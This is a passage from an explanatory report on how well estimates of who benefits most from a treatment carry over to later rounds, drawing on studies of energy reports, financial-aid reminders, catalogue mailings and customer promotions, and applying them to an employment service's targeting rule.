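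Offices should switch in random order, because those that volunteer to go first are likely to be unusual. Allcott (2012), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found that early sites were unusual in 111 randomised trials of letters that encourage American households to save electricity. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effects at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed data on individual households. One reason was that utilities in more environmentalist areas adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly.

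Of these designs, only varying the treated share, as the French counselling experiment did, is aimed specifically at displacement. It can be combined with a staggered rollout if some offices switch to the new rule with more places than others.

### Did old estimates hold up in later rounds?

The Air Force Academy tested its forecast by putting the rule into practice and found a loss where it had predicted a gain. Most other evidence comes from records of randomised marketing campaigns, energy programmes and reminders, which researchers use to work out what a targeting rule would have achieved in a later round. In these studies the average effect often changed considerably, but estimates of who benefits more than others seem to have held up somewhat better.

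Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two experiments that tested text and email reminders to renew applications for federal financial aid at community colleges of the City University of New York. In 2017, among 25,167 students at three colleges, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018, among 40,638 students at five colleges, they raised it from 38% to 50%. The average effect nearly doubled, from 6.4 percentage points to 12.1.

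A prediction based on the 2017 results would have put the 2018 rate among reminded students about 7 points too low, although the rate without reminders hardly changed. So ε was at least 1 point for the outcome without a reminder and 7 points for the outcome with one, unless a different mix of students explains part of the change. The two rounds also differed in which colleges took part, and some of the 2018 texts invited students to reply. The comparison therefore can't show that the same reminder became more effective, but it shows how far an average can move when a programme keeps its name and purpose and some of its details change.

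Athey and colleagues checked the 2017 model on held-out students from the same year and repeated the exercise for 2018, but they did not test the 2017 model on the 2018 students. When predicted effects differed by 10 points, actual effects differed by between 5.5 and 7.9 points, depending on the year and method. These figures are imprecise, and none alone rules out the full 10 points. But they suggest that a forecast based on the predicted effects would have exaggerated the benefit of targeting even if the year, college and rule had stayed the same.

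The 2017 data also show that a service that gives priority to people with the worst prospects can achieve less than one that chooses by lottery. Reminding only the half of students who were least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third of the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have achieved half of that benefit, and reminding the half with the largest estimated effects about 68%. Athey and colleagues think that a light reminder works best for students who are already close to applying. A vocational course may well work differently.

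*Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) tests old estimates more directly. The New England utility Eversource sent households regular reports comparing their electricity use with that of similar neighbours, and introduced the reports in randomised waves. Knittel and Stolper trained a causal forest on 203,248 households from waves that began in 2014, then used it to decide which of 44,146 households in the 2015 and 2016 waves should get the reports. They weighed the value of the saved electricity and the reports' value to recipients against the cost of sending them, $7 a year.

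The forest's choices produced 2.95 times the net benefit of the utility's actual assignment. When Knittel and Stolper instead split all households at random, so that the training and test groups were alike, the factor was 4.8. The lower figure is still a large gain, even though the later households used less electricity and had more expensive homes. The two factors can't be compared exactly, because the actual assignment may have been better or worse in the later waves. The value recipients place on the reports comes from a formula based on an earlier study, so the test covers only the electricity savings.

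More complicated models did not always do better. A regression with many interactions between household characteristics predicted that no household in the later waves was worth sending a report to. The forest did just 9% better than a model that used only past electricity consumption, and that difference could be due to chance. If a simple pattern explains most of who benefits, a service may lose little by relying on it and can more easily ask whether the pattern will continue under a new rule.

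*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation* (Hitsch, Misra and Zhang, 2018) uses a company's catalogue mailings to compare two ways of choosing recipients. Indirect methods predict what a customer will spend with and without a catalogue and subtract one from the other, while direct methods estimate the difference itself. Rules based on the direct methods typically did better, both among customers from the original population and in data collected a year later. This is good evidence that the ranking of methods lasted, but the ranking can stay the same even if the profit forecasts become less accurate.

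In *Targeting Prospective Customers*, Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020) trained seven machine-learning methods on a large field experiment with promotions for new customers. In a second experiment, they tested the resulting rules against rules that treated everybody the same. Methods that model how customers respond made better use of good training data, but lost their lead when the data no longer matched the setting. Two of the problems they studied closely match what the premises here exclude. No Feedback excludes "covariate shift", a change in the mix of customers, and Stable CATE excludes "concept shift", a change in how customers with given characteristics respond.

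Adjusting for individual characteristics may not remove the largest errors. *From Local to Global* (2019) examined a natural experiment on fertility that can be repeated with census data from many countries, going back to 1960. Features of the wider setting were more useful than individual characteristics for predicting the effect in a new place or period. An employment service usually has plenty of data on individuals but covers only one or a few labour markets, so it has less information about differences between settings, which mattered more in that study.

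A treatment's effect can also change when people receive it repeatedly. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analysed marketing experiments with nearly half a million customers and found that people responded less with repeated exposure and recovered only slowly. In a held-out test, their targeting model, which allowed for these changes, contacted far fewer customers but still increased revenue on average, by more than 10% in some settings. A job service would face a similar problem if its new rule kept sending the same high-risk people on courses. It could add the number of earlier courses to the covariates, but it would then need records of people who had taken two courses and were starting a third.
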